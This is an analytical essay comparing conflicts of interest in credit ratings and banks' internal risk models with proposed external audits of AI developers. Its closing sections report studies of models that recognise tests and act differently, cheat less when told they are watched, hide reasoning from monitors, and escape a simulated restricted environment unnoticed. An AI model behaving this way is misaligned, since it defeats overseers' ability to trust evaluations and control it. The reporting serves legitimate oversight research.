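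Insurers are already contesting the next step, a change to the charges on other asset-backed securities (St. Clair, 2026, *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*). They have also turned to another structure, the rated note feeder, which invests in a private credit fund and issues rated notes, so that an insurer can own a bond instead of a share of the fund. Moody's has warned that these feeders save capital but carry credit risk that no downturn has tested (Rosanes, 2026, *Life insurers’ fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny*).

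## Outside auditors for AI developers

A life insurer that wants a lower capital charge can choose which agency rates its bonds. AI developers have had at least as much control over the outsiders who test their systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this testing worked at the end of 2025. Developers took part voluntarily, under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and had a large say in what the testers examined, when, and what they published. Most testers could only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer could. They relied on the developer's goodwill for access to its next model, and sometimes for money.

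A few engagements went further. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models and saw enough of the unredacted material to say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. In 2026 the White House and several legislatures began turning such arrangements into commitments and laws.

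### What the accord and the laws require

| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act, for the largest developers | Connecticut pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, six companies | House bill, introduced July 2026 | Law, runs July 2027 to June 2030 |
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The developer, among licensed verifiers | The developer, among up to five approved verifiers |
| Access | Unspecified | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Left to each verifier's program |
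| Publication | Unspecified | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Yearly report to the state attorney general |
| Benefit of approval | Unspecified | No direct reward | Limited use as evidence in lawsuits |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) On December 3, they added a commitment to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a lenient firm.

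The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is far more specific. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI, one of the companies the bill would bind, supports it. The bill creates two kinds of check. In the first, a "large" developer, meaning one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, would have to hire a third party every year to determine whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor would not need a license, but neither it nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and its fee could not depend on the result.

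A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion of such spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's conduct are good enough by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property.

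The verifier must report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has two weeks to explain how it will respond, and the verifier has another week to state whether that response is enough. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model. In other cases, a bad report brings publicity but no fine. The bill fines developers up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, open their records or publish the results, although later regulations could also require them to correct the problems the verifier finds.

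Connecticut took a different route with a law enacted on May 27, 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) describes a pilot program in which an organization that wants to verify AI models proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with measurable targets. If someone sues over an injury or property damage caused by a verified model, the developer can show the court its certificate, but only for the risks that the certificate covers. A developer that acted recklessly or misled the verifier loses this right. The certificate has no effect in cases that the state brings.

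California's SB 813, which failed, would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a state-accredited private body, as AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains. A bill in the New York State Senate defines a verifier as someone whom the developer has "retained, contracted, or otherwise engaged." The FRONTIER Act would block much of this state activity. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits and verification of catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Act might still allow a voluntary scheme such as Connecticut's.

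Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to outside evaluations, if they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that a company that signs the code and complies with it is presumed to conform with the EU's AI Act.

### The case for private verifiers

The theory behind the American schemes comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, who also co-wrote the comprehension-audit proposal with Bodkin and colleagues. In her "regulatory markets," the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, has argued for a version called "private governance," which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. According to AI Frontiers, supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies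 do and that technical rules written into law would soon be outdated. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in the statute.

Brundage and colleagues add that private auditors keep power over AI from concentrating in one institution. They want governments to set minimum standards and discipline bad auditors, much as they do in accounting. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so the paper's case for private auditors deserves some caution. The paper's own figures also weaken the claim that governments cannot build the expertise. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

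Fathom expects results from a "competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes." Competition among rating agencies did not produce accurate ratings, because issuers chose which agency rated them. To address this, Fathom would let the government revoke the license of a verifier whose work fails in practice. The argument for regulatory markets therefore depends on whether regulators can recognize bad verification and will act on it.

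### How much an audit can establish

A credit rating summarized a security as a letter grade, and buyers often could not tell how much work had gone into the rating. Brundage and colleagues would require AI auditors to disclose how much work went into an audit, using four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | Length and access | What it would still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; questions to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
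| 2, moderate | Months; internal records, staff interviews, partial view inside the model | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; full view of models, logs and safety decisions | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

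The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level could be achieved immediately. They expected the second to be achievable by mid-2026 and thought the third might be ready in early 2027 if investment came quickly. They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

At the first level, auditors take most of what the developer tells them at face value, much like the rating analysts who took a mortgage security's existing rating as an input and never looked at the loans. At the second level, they rerun a sample of the developer's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

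The paper also wants auditors to judge the whole company, because an audit can be right about one model and wrong about the danger. The company may have a riskier version in internal use. It may give the audited model a new tool a week later, or protect its public product well and its stored model weights badly. Components that are safe alone can also be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat does damage once software lets it carry out long chains of actions. The CDO-squared posed a similar problem, since separate ratings did not show how the tranches in its pool would fail together. (The comparison with CDOs is an inference.)

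The safeguards for independence include public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. They grow stricter with each level. But Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the developer to pay for the audit only from the third level up, and that level was not yet feasible when they wrote. The audits that companies can buy now therefore have the weakest protection against conflicts of interest.

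### The resemblance to rating agencies

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers under all the American frameworks, which gives verifiers a reason to go easy on them. The same arrangement failed with rating agencies. The FRONTIER Act's ban on linking an annual auditor's fee to the result helps only a little, because it protects this year's fee but still lets the developer hire someone else next year.

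Verifiers would also depend on very few clients. If three verifiers divided six developers evenly, each developer would supply half of its verifier's income from this work. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They ask auditors at the second level to diversify their revenue, which will be hard in a market this small. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry before they can be licensed, although AI companies are the only customers for the licensed service.

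Under Connecticut's design, each verifier would set its own standard, as rating agencies did for AAA tranches, so a developer could shop for a lenient standard as well as a lenient verifier. The state must approve each standard and could prevent this by rejecting weak ones. The FRONTIER Act sets a single but vague standard for everyone. Nobody can reliably measure a future model's benefits or its chance of causing a catastrophe, so a verifier that wants to please a client can estimate the benefits high or the risk low without breaking a rule.

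The legal value of approval varies more than the payment arrangements do. Under SB 813, verifiers would have sold developers a license, in Partnoy's terms, because the liability shield would have been worth buying even from a verifier whose judgment nobody trusted. Connecticut's certificate is worth much less, and a favorable report under the FRONTIER Act brings no legal privilege. Demand for inflated approvals should be weakest under the FRONTIER Act, though it could grow if insurers or government buyers began to require favorable reports.

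The FRONTIER Act shields verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from willful misconduct. A verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. Rating agencies had similar protection before the financial crisis, and exposing them to lawsuits afterward made them more cautious but did little to improve their accuracy. A small nonprofit could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so few organizations might accept a license without some protection.

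With lawsuits almost ruled out, verifiers are disciplined mainly by the threat of losing their license. Under the bill, the department must revoke a verifier's license if models it verified fall short of the safety standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Revoking a license would be hard if only two or three verifiers were qualified, since their clients would have few alternatives. The three large rating agencies kept their federal recognition after 2008. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI.

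These specialists move between AI developers and auditors, as rating analysts did when they left for banks whose deals they had rated. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI before he set up AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing. Experience inside a developer helps an auditor know where to look. The greater danger is an auditor who hopes to be hired by the company under review. A waiting period before auditors can join companies they have reviewed addresses this, but the profession is so small that long waiting periods would also keep out many of the people who know how to do the work.

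### Publishing the best of many tests

The best measurements of something like rating shopping in AI come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues, found that the site let a handful of companies test several private variants before a release and withdraw any scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released its Llama 4 models.

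Choosing the best score inflates it even if every test is conducted honestly. Suppose a company submits *n* equally good variants, and their scores vary by luck around the true value, following a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The best of two scores will be too high by 0.56*σ* on average, the best of ten by 1.54*σ*, and the best of 27 by about 2*σ*. Singh and colleagues submitted identical copies of one model and received different scores, which confirmed that luck plays a part. Meta's variants were presumably not identical, so some of the best one's advantage would have been real.

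The favored companies also received more information about the test. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the data from the site's votes, while 83 models with openly published weights together got less than a third. In their experiments, training on such data improved a model's performance on questions like the site's by up to 112% in relative terms. Banks had a comparable advantage when they could run the rating agencies' software before applying for a rating.

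The study shows that developers will run private trials and publish results selectively when a test's operator allows it. The test was a popularity ranking rather than a safety audit, and the companies broke no law. An auditor could counter private trials by running its tests where the developer cannot observe them, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and could counter selective publication by reporting every version it tested.

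### Tests that others can repeat, and failures too rare to count

AI auditors have one large advantage over rating agencies, which is that others can check their findings much sooner. A rating predicted how a security would perform over several years, so nobody could check it until those years had passed. If an auditor finds that a model can't help with a certain kind of cyberattack, a second auditor can test that finding within weeks. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. A second financial model exposed the coding error at Moody's in much the same way.

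An audit can also cover a company's conduct. A skeptical auditor can establish from documents and interviews whether the company ran the safety tests it promised before a release or let a manager waive them, even if the auditor doesn't understand why the model behaves as it does. The FRONTIER Act requires each report to describe its methods and any limits on the verifier's access, which gives readers much more to question than buyers of AAA tranches had.

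Repeating a test shows only that the result is stable, so a second auditor who uses the same poor test will reach the same wrong answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Some models can also recognize a test and behave differently during it. A developer may change its product within days, which is why Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the facts behind them change.

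The greater disadvantage is the lack of a record of failures comparable to bond defaults. Researchers could show that certain ratings had been too high because thousands of rated securities failed. Suppose, for illustration, that six AI developers each receive two favorable reports a year, and that 1% of those reports precede a catastrophe. Over ten years there would be 120 reports and a 30% chance of no catastrophe (0.99¹²⁰). If the rate were 2%, the chance would still be 9%. With events this rare, no one could tell from a good record whether verifiers had been careful or lucky, and dividing the reports among several verifiers would make them even harder to compare.

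### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. A regulator could assign verifiers by lot from the licensed pool, so that pleasing one client would not help a verifier win the next. The finance industry never tried this with credit ratings. The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign rating agencies to structured products, but the final Dodd-Frank Act only ordered a study of the idea.

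A field experiment in another industry supports having someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, studied pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant chose and paid its auditor. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other teams repeated some of their measurements. Auditors in this group reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

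The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of random assignment. The repeated measurements probably mattered, and they were possible because anyone with the right instrument can measure chimney emissions. The lesson carries over best to AI tests that a second team can rerun, and less well to judgments about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, on which two honest verifiers may disagree. Random assignment also requires enough qualified firms to choose from, and an expert in biological weapons cannot replace one in computer security. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting to fill such gaps.

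A common fund would remove the financial tie between auditors and developers, even if developers kept some say in choosing the auditor. Brundage and colleagues list possible sources of money, including an industry levy, a pool run by a regulator, and insurers, but recommend none because the evidence is limited. The cost should not be an obstacle. Two second-level audits a year for each of six companies would cost about $12 million in total at the low end of their estimate. Six developers that barely met the spending threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top tier would together spend $20 billion a year on AI, so a levy of 0.06% would cover the audits. Whoever ran the fund would still have to decide what consequences the auditors' findings should have. US insurers took more risk even when loss estimates were unbiased, because the regulators' capital formula was too lenient.

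Government testers don't depend on developers for business, can handle secret information about weapons, and have already found faults before release. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and an agency may face political pressure to approve a national champion. Governments could avoid much of the staffing problem by leaving the main audits to private firms and repeating a random sample of their tests, as the teams in Gujarat did.

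Published track records would help buyers and regulators choose among verifiers, provided they covered events more frequent than catastrophes. A verifier could publish dated predictions of what a model can do, how often outsiders will break its safeguards, and which weaknesses the developer will fix. Others could score these predictions within months. Connecticut takes a step in this direction by requiring verifiers to name measurable targets in advance. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the FRONTIER Act needs records made at the time of each decision, because otherwise oversight begins too late.

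The bill would also make it difficult for outsiders to score the verifiers. It would exempt assessment reports from freedom of information requests and let the developer prepare the redacted public copy, though officials could challenge the redactions. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. Griffin and Tang could compare S&P's ratings with S&P's own model only because they had the agency's records. To check AI verifiers in the same way, researchers would need access to the unredacted reports, under rules that protect security secrets.

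## Letting makers measure their own risk

Rating agencies and auditors are at least separate from the companies whose products they judge. From the late 1990s, bank supervisors gave up even that separation for the largest banks, letting them calculate the risk of their own assets and basing their capital requirements on the results.

### Why supervisors accepted the banks' models

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on standards that each country writes into its own law. Its first accord, in 1988, sorted assets into a few classes, each with a fixed risk weight. Almost every company loan had a weight of 100%, whether the borrower was sound or close to failure. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) recounts how critics soon objected that banks had a reason to prefer the riskier assets in a class, because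 these earned more and required no extra capital.

Trading desks at large banks already calculated a finer measure, value-at-risk, which is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. A 1996 amendment to the accord let banks use this figure to set their capital. A bank estimated the loss that its trading portfolio had a 1% chance of exceeding over ten days, and held at least three times that amount in capital.

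Basel II, the Committee's second accord, extended the idea to loans. A bank could keep the fixed weights or ask its supervisor to approve its internal models. Supporters expected the models to reflect what the bank knew about its borrowers, and expected banks to measure risk carefully because they used the same estimates to run their business. In Germany, which introduced the system in 2007, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years. Regulators also set the formula so that banks using models had to hold slightly less capital on average, to offset the cost of building the models.

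### The Basel II formula

The formula for company loans has four inputs:

- PD, the probability that the borrower defaults within a year
- LGD, or loss given default, the share of the debt that the bank then loses
- EAD, or exposure at default, the amount owed at that point
- *M*, the loan's remaining maturity in years

Under the "foundation" version a bank estimates only PD, and the regulator supplies standard values for the rest. Under the "advanced" version it estimates all four. The capital required per dollar of exposure is

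*K* = LGD × [ Φ( (Φ⁻¹(PD) + √*ρ* · Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − *ρ*) ) − PD ] × (1 + (*M* − 2.5)*b*) / (1 − 1.5*b*)

The term beginning with Φ is the one that sized AAA tranches, with a permitted failure probability of 0.1%. It gives the default rate in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. Subtracting PD removes the losses of an average year, which banks are supposed to cover from reserves. The final factor charges more for longer loans, which can lose value well before anyone defaults. The regulator also fixes the correlation *ρ* and the maturity term *b*, both as functions of PD:

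*ρ* = 0.12 + 0.12 · e^(−50·PD)

*b* = (0.11852 − 0.05478 · ln PD)²

The bank multiplies *K* by EAD to get the required capital. The risk weight is 12.5 × *K* because capital is 8% of the weighted amount. The table shows the calculation for a $10 million loan with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. It omits a 6% surcharge that Basel II added to the total.

| | PD = 1% | PD = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
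| Correlation *ρ* | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the one-in-a-thousand year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Capital required | $739,000 | $557,000 |

Halving the estimated probability of default from 1% to 0.5% cuts the required capital by $182,000, about a quarter, though the loan is as risky as before. The fixed weight would have required $800,000. A supervisor would also struggle to show that the lower estimate was wrong. If a bank has 100 such borrowers who default independently, the chance that none defaults in a given year is 37% when the true probability is 1% and 61% when it is 0.5%.

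A half-point cut in the probability of default (PD) lowers the risk weight more when the PD starts lower. Cutting the PD from 1% to 0.5% lowers the risk weight by 23 percentage points, whereas cutting it from 2.5% to 2% lowers it by only 7.

### German loans under two sets of rules

German supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank could have some company loans under its own models and others still under the fixed weights until their portfolios were approved. It reported a probability of default (PD) for both groups, but only the first group's PDs affected its capital requirement. Behn and colleagues used this overlap to study the 45 German banks that had applied to use models, using central bank records of loans from 2008 to 2012.

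For loans still under the fixed weights, banks reported an average probability of default (PD) of 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% of the loans defaulted each year. For loans under the models, banks reported an average PD of 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% defaulted each year. Using actual default rates would have raised the banks' required capital for the loans under the models by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

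The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrowers, so the researchers also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. A probability of default (PD) is supposed to describe the borrower and not the loan, so every bank's estimate should be about the same. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they were used to set a bank's capital than when they were not.

The banks seem to have known that their models understated risk. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on the loans under their models and 7.9% on the others. The researchers had to infer these rates from repayment schedules and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. The understatement was larger at thinly capitalized banks, which had more to gain from it.

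Banks do not appear to have lowered the estimated probability of default (PD) on existing loans, since it did not change significantly when a loan moved from one regime to the other. But by 2010, PDs on loans made in the first year of the new rules understated defaults by about one percentage point more than PDs on loans made the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people use it as a target. For instance, a loan officer who hears that a client's biggest customer is leaving has less reason to record it if doing so raises the bank's capital requirement.

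Supervisors had examined banks' risk models closely and approved the better ones first. The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at predicting which borrowers would default, but they underestimated risk overall, and a bank's total capital depends only on the overall level of estimated risk.

### One loan, several estimates

In *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared different banks' risk estimates for the same loans. When several large US lenders share a loan, they report to a common supervisory program, and from 2009 banks adopting Basel II had to include their risk estimates in those reports. The sample has 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they measured how far a bank's estimated probability of default (PD) was from the median of the banks reporting on it.

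Some banks consistently estimated lower probabilities of default (PDs), and they tended to be those with the least capital. The gap in PD between a weakly and a strongly capitalized bank could reach one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by a third. The pattern also held within individual banks over time, so it can't be explained by some banks having a lasting tendency toward caution that leads them both to hold more capital and to expect more defaults. It was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know least. The low-capital banks' PDs were also worse at explaining the interest rates on the loans.

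Unlike the German study, this one did not check estimates against actual defaults, so it can show that a bank's estimate was lower than its peers' but not that it was wrong. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements. A Federal Reserve study of nine banks found that their PDs for shared loans differed substantially, but that only a few banks differed from the median consistently in one direction, so much of the disagreement may be noise.

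The two larger studies also found conflicting patterns, which the researchers in each case treat as evidence that banks understated risk to save capital. In Germany, banks understated PDs most for safe borrowers. The researchers' explanation is that the formula is steep at low PDs, so a small cut in the PD saves a lot of capital. In the United States, the bias of low-capital banks was greater for risky borrowers. Plosser and Santos's explanation is that the same curve is flat at high PDs, so a bank needs a bigger cut to save any capital. If a desire to save capital can explain either pattern, neither pattern is strong evidence of it. The link between understatement and thin capital, which both studies found, is better evidence.

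In 2013, the Basel Committee published its own comparison, in which it gave banks identical hypothetical portfolios and asked how much capital their models would require. For one diversified trading portfolio, the answers ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million. For loans, most of the 32 banks' answers would have moved a 10% capital ratio by less than one percentage point, but the outliers would have moved it by two. As in Germany, the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. The Committee also estimated that up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from differences in what they owned. No money depended on the answers, so the exercise measured how much discretion the rules left to banks, but not how banks used it.

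### Trading desks and the penalty for being wrong

Supervisors can compare a bank's value-at-risk with its trading results almost at once, because a trading desk makes or loses money every day, while loan defaults take years to accumulate. This check is called backtesting, and a day on which the loss exceeds the stated figure is an exception. An accurate 99% measure should produce two or three exceptions in a year of about 250 trading days. Up to four leave the bank in the green zone, five to nine put it in the yellow zone, and ten or more put it in the red zone. The multiplier that sets the bank's capital rises from 3 at four exceptions to 4 at ten.

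The test is fairly imprecise. By the binomial distribution, an accurate model has an 11% chance of falling outside the green zone in a given year, and a model whose losses exceed the stated figure at twice the intended rate has a 44% chance of staying inside it.

In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) collected 497 quarterly observations of exceptions, days when a bank's trading loss exceeded its own value-at-risk estimate, at large US, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should give 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The average was 0.54, but it was only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. The models looked excessively cautious in the calm years, so a supervisor who trusted that record would have been misled.

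When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, after controlling for the bank's usual record and for conditions that affected all banks that quarter. This is better evidence that banks were understating risk than the overall rise in exceptions, which an unexpected crisis could also have caused. Riskier portfolios cannot explain the link between equity and exceptions, because a riskier portfolio should have a higher stated figure. Banks with little equity also adjusted their figures less when markets became more volatile.

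A bank that understates its risk saves capital now but risks a penalty later if losses expose it. Understating risk is most attractive when capital is scarce. The zones may even have worsened the problem just inside the yellow zone. Banks there went on to have almost five times as many exceptions as banks just below the line, perhaps because they had already incurred most of the extra scrutiny and had less to lose from further exceptions.

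### The London Whale

In early 2012, an investment office of JPMorgan Chase in London held such large positions in credit derivatives that other traders called its trader Bruno Iksil the London Whale. In January the office's value-at-risk pushed the bank over its limit for several days. Executives temporarily raised the limit, and the office hurried to finish a new model that it considered more accurate. The bank's model reviewers approved it at the end of the month after limited backtesting. The office's value-at-risk fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. JPMorgan had told its supervisor, the Comptroller of the Currency, to expect a drop of about 44%, and the supervisor raised no objection.

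The bank's own inquiry later found that staff ran the model through a series of spreadsheets, copying data from one to the next by hand. One formula, meant to measure how much a rate had changed, mistakenly divided the difference between the old and new rates by their sum instead of their average. For a rate that rises from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 4.8% instead of the correct 9.5%. The error probably halved the measured volatility.

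The traders kept buying, and between January and the end of March the portfolio roughly tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion. In May, JPMorgan dropped the new model and restated its average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. It lost about $6.2 billion on the trades.

Like the coding error at Moody's, the mistake was innocent, and it lasted because it suited the people who might have caught it. If the office's measured risk had doubled without explanation, people would have asked questions the same day. Self-measurement can hurt the bank as well as the public. In this case, JPMorgan's managers relied on the same number as the supervisor did.

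### The defense of internal models, and the repairs

None of the studies shows that fixed weights work better than banks' own models. The German banks' models distinguished good borrowers from bad ones well, which a fixed weight cannot do. After the reform, the banks using models increased their lending most to the borrowers they rated safest, as the regulators had intended, but they also understated the risk of those loans the most. Behn and colleagues do not claim to have weighed the gains from better lending against the loss of capital.

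Some disagreement between banks is also useful. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, finds that shared loans carry higher interest rates when the lenders' estimates of the probability of default differ more, whether the disagreement comes from their models, their incentives or their private information. If every bank had to use the same model, an error in it would affect them all together. Critics answer that information is of little use to a supervisor who receives it only after the bank has adjusted it. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued in 2012 that the rules had become too complex to work.

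The Basel Committee kept internal models in its December 2017 reform but restricted their use. It withdrew the advanced version for loans to large companies and to other banks, which default so rarely that a bank has little data for estimating losses. It withdrew models entirely for shareholdings and for operational risks such as fraud. It also set an output floor, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give.

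The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate but doesn't make the estimate more accurate. Suppose a bank had only loans like the one in the table, with a standard weight of 100%. With the floor, cutting its PD estimates from 1% to 0.5% would lower its average weight from 92.3% to 72.5% instead of 69.6%. The bank would keep most of the saving, but would gain nothing from further cuts. A bank at the floor also faces something like the 1988 problem again, because a riskier loan requires no more capital than a safe one in the same standard-weight class.

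The European Union has applied the floor since January 2025 and is raising it in steps, to 55% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2030. It postponed the accompanying rules on trading risk until 2027. US law is stricter, because a provision of Dodd-Frank that still applies in 2026 sets the floor at the full standard requirement. A large bank's models can raise its requirement above that level but not reduce it below. In 2023 US regulators proposed ending the use of internal models for credit risk, but they began rewriting the plan after strong opposition from banks.

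### AI developers as their own examiners

An AI developer is in a similar position to a bank with an approved model, although this comparison is an inference. Outside auditors see some systems, but the developer designs and runs most of the tests and decides which results justify a release. If a test suggests that a model is dangerous, the developer may have to delay a product or add safeguards that customers dislike. Thin capital made banks' risk estimates worse, and falling behind competitors probably puts similar pressure on a developer.

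Developers also use AI to grade the results, because a test can produce far more text than people can read. In one exercise, GPT-5 Thinking graded replies from five OpenAI models, including itself, for 19 kinds of undesirable behavior. Anthropic uses a model as a judge in its behavioral audits. Such a judge can apply one standard to thousands of cases, but it may miss faults it shares with the system it grades.

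A language model can also detect that it is being tested, which no loan or security can do. Banks redesigned CDOs to suit the rating agencies' software, but an analyst's simulation did not change the chance that a mortgage would default. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected laboratory conditions and reduced their emissions until the test was over. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do this, whereas a language model can detect a test from clues in the task without anyone intending it to.

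The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let overseers follow what AI systems do are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

In 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The institute also found that recent models can solve much harder problems than earlier models could without writing out their reasoning. The hardest mathematics problems that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved this way would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6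 minutes for the hardest that earlier models solved. Recent models also more reliably leave particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though not yet over very long texts.

In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitoring program watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards switched off but still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

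These findings matter for self-testing because a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways testers learn that it suspects a test. In the German study, interest rates gave researchers a second record of what the banks believed, one the banks had no reason to adjust for the regulator. Written reasoning gives AI testers a similar second record, but it is becoming less complete.

### Does recognizing a test change the result?

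A model's awareness that it might be in a test may not change its behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic, which used tools that read a model's internal states and had a judge model decide whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In cheema's view, Anthropic gives little idea of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

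In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same statement lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial task, and the author calls the work very tentative.

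*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found an error in the other direction. It compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose raised its score substantially, and giving it a false purpose lowered its score. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

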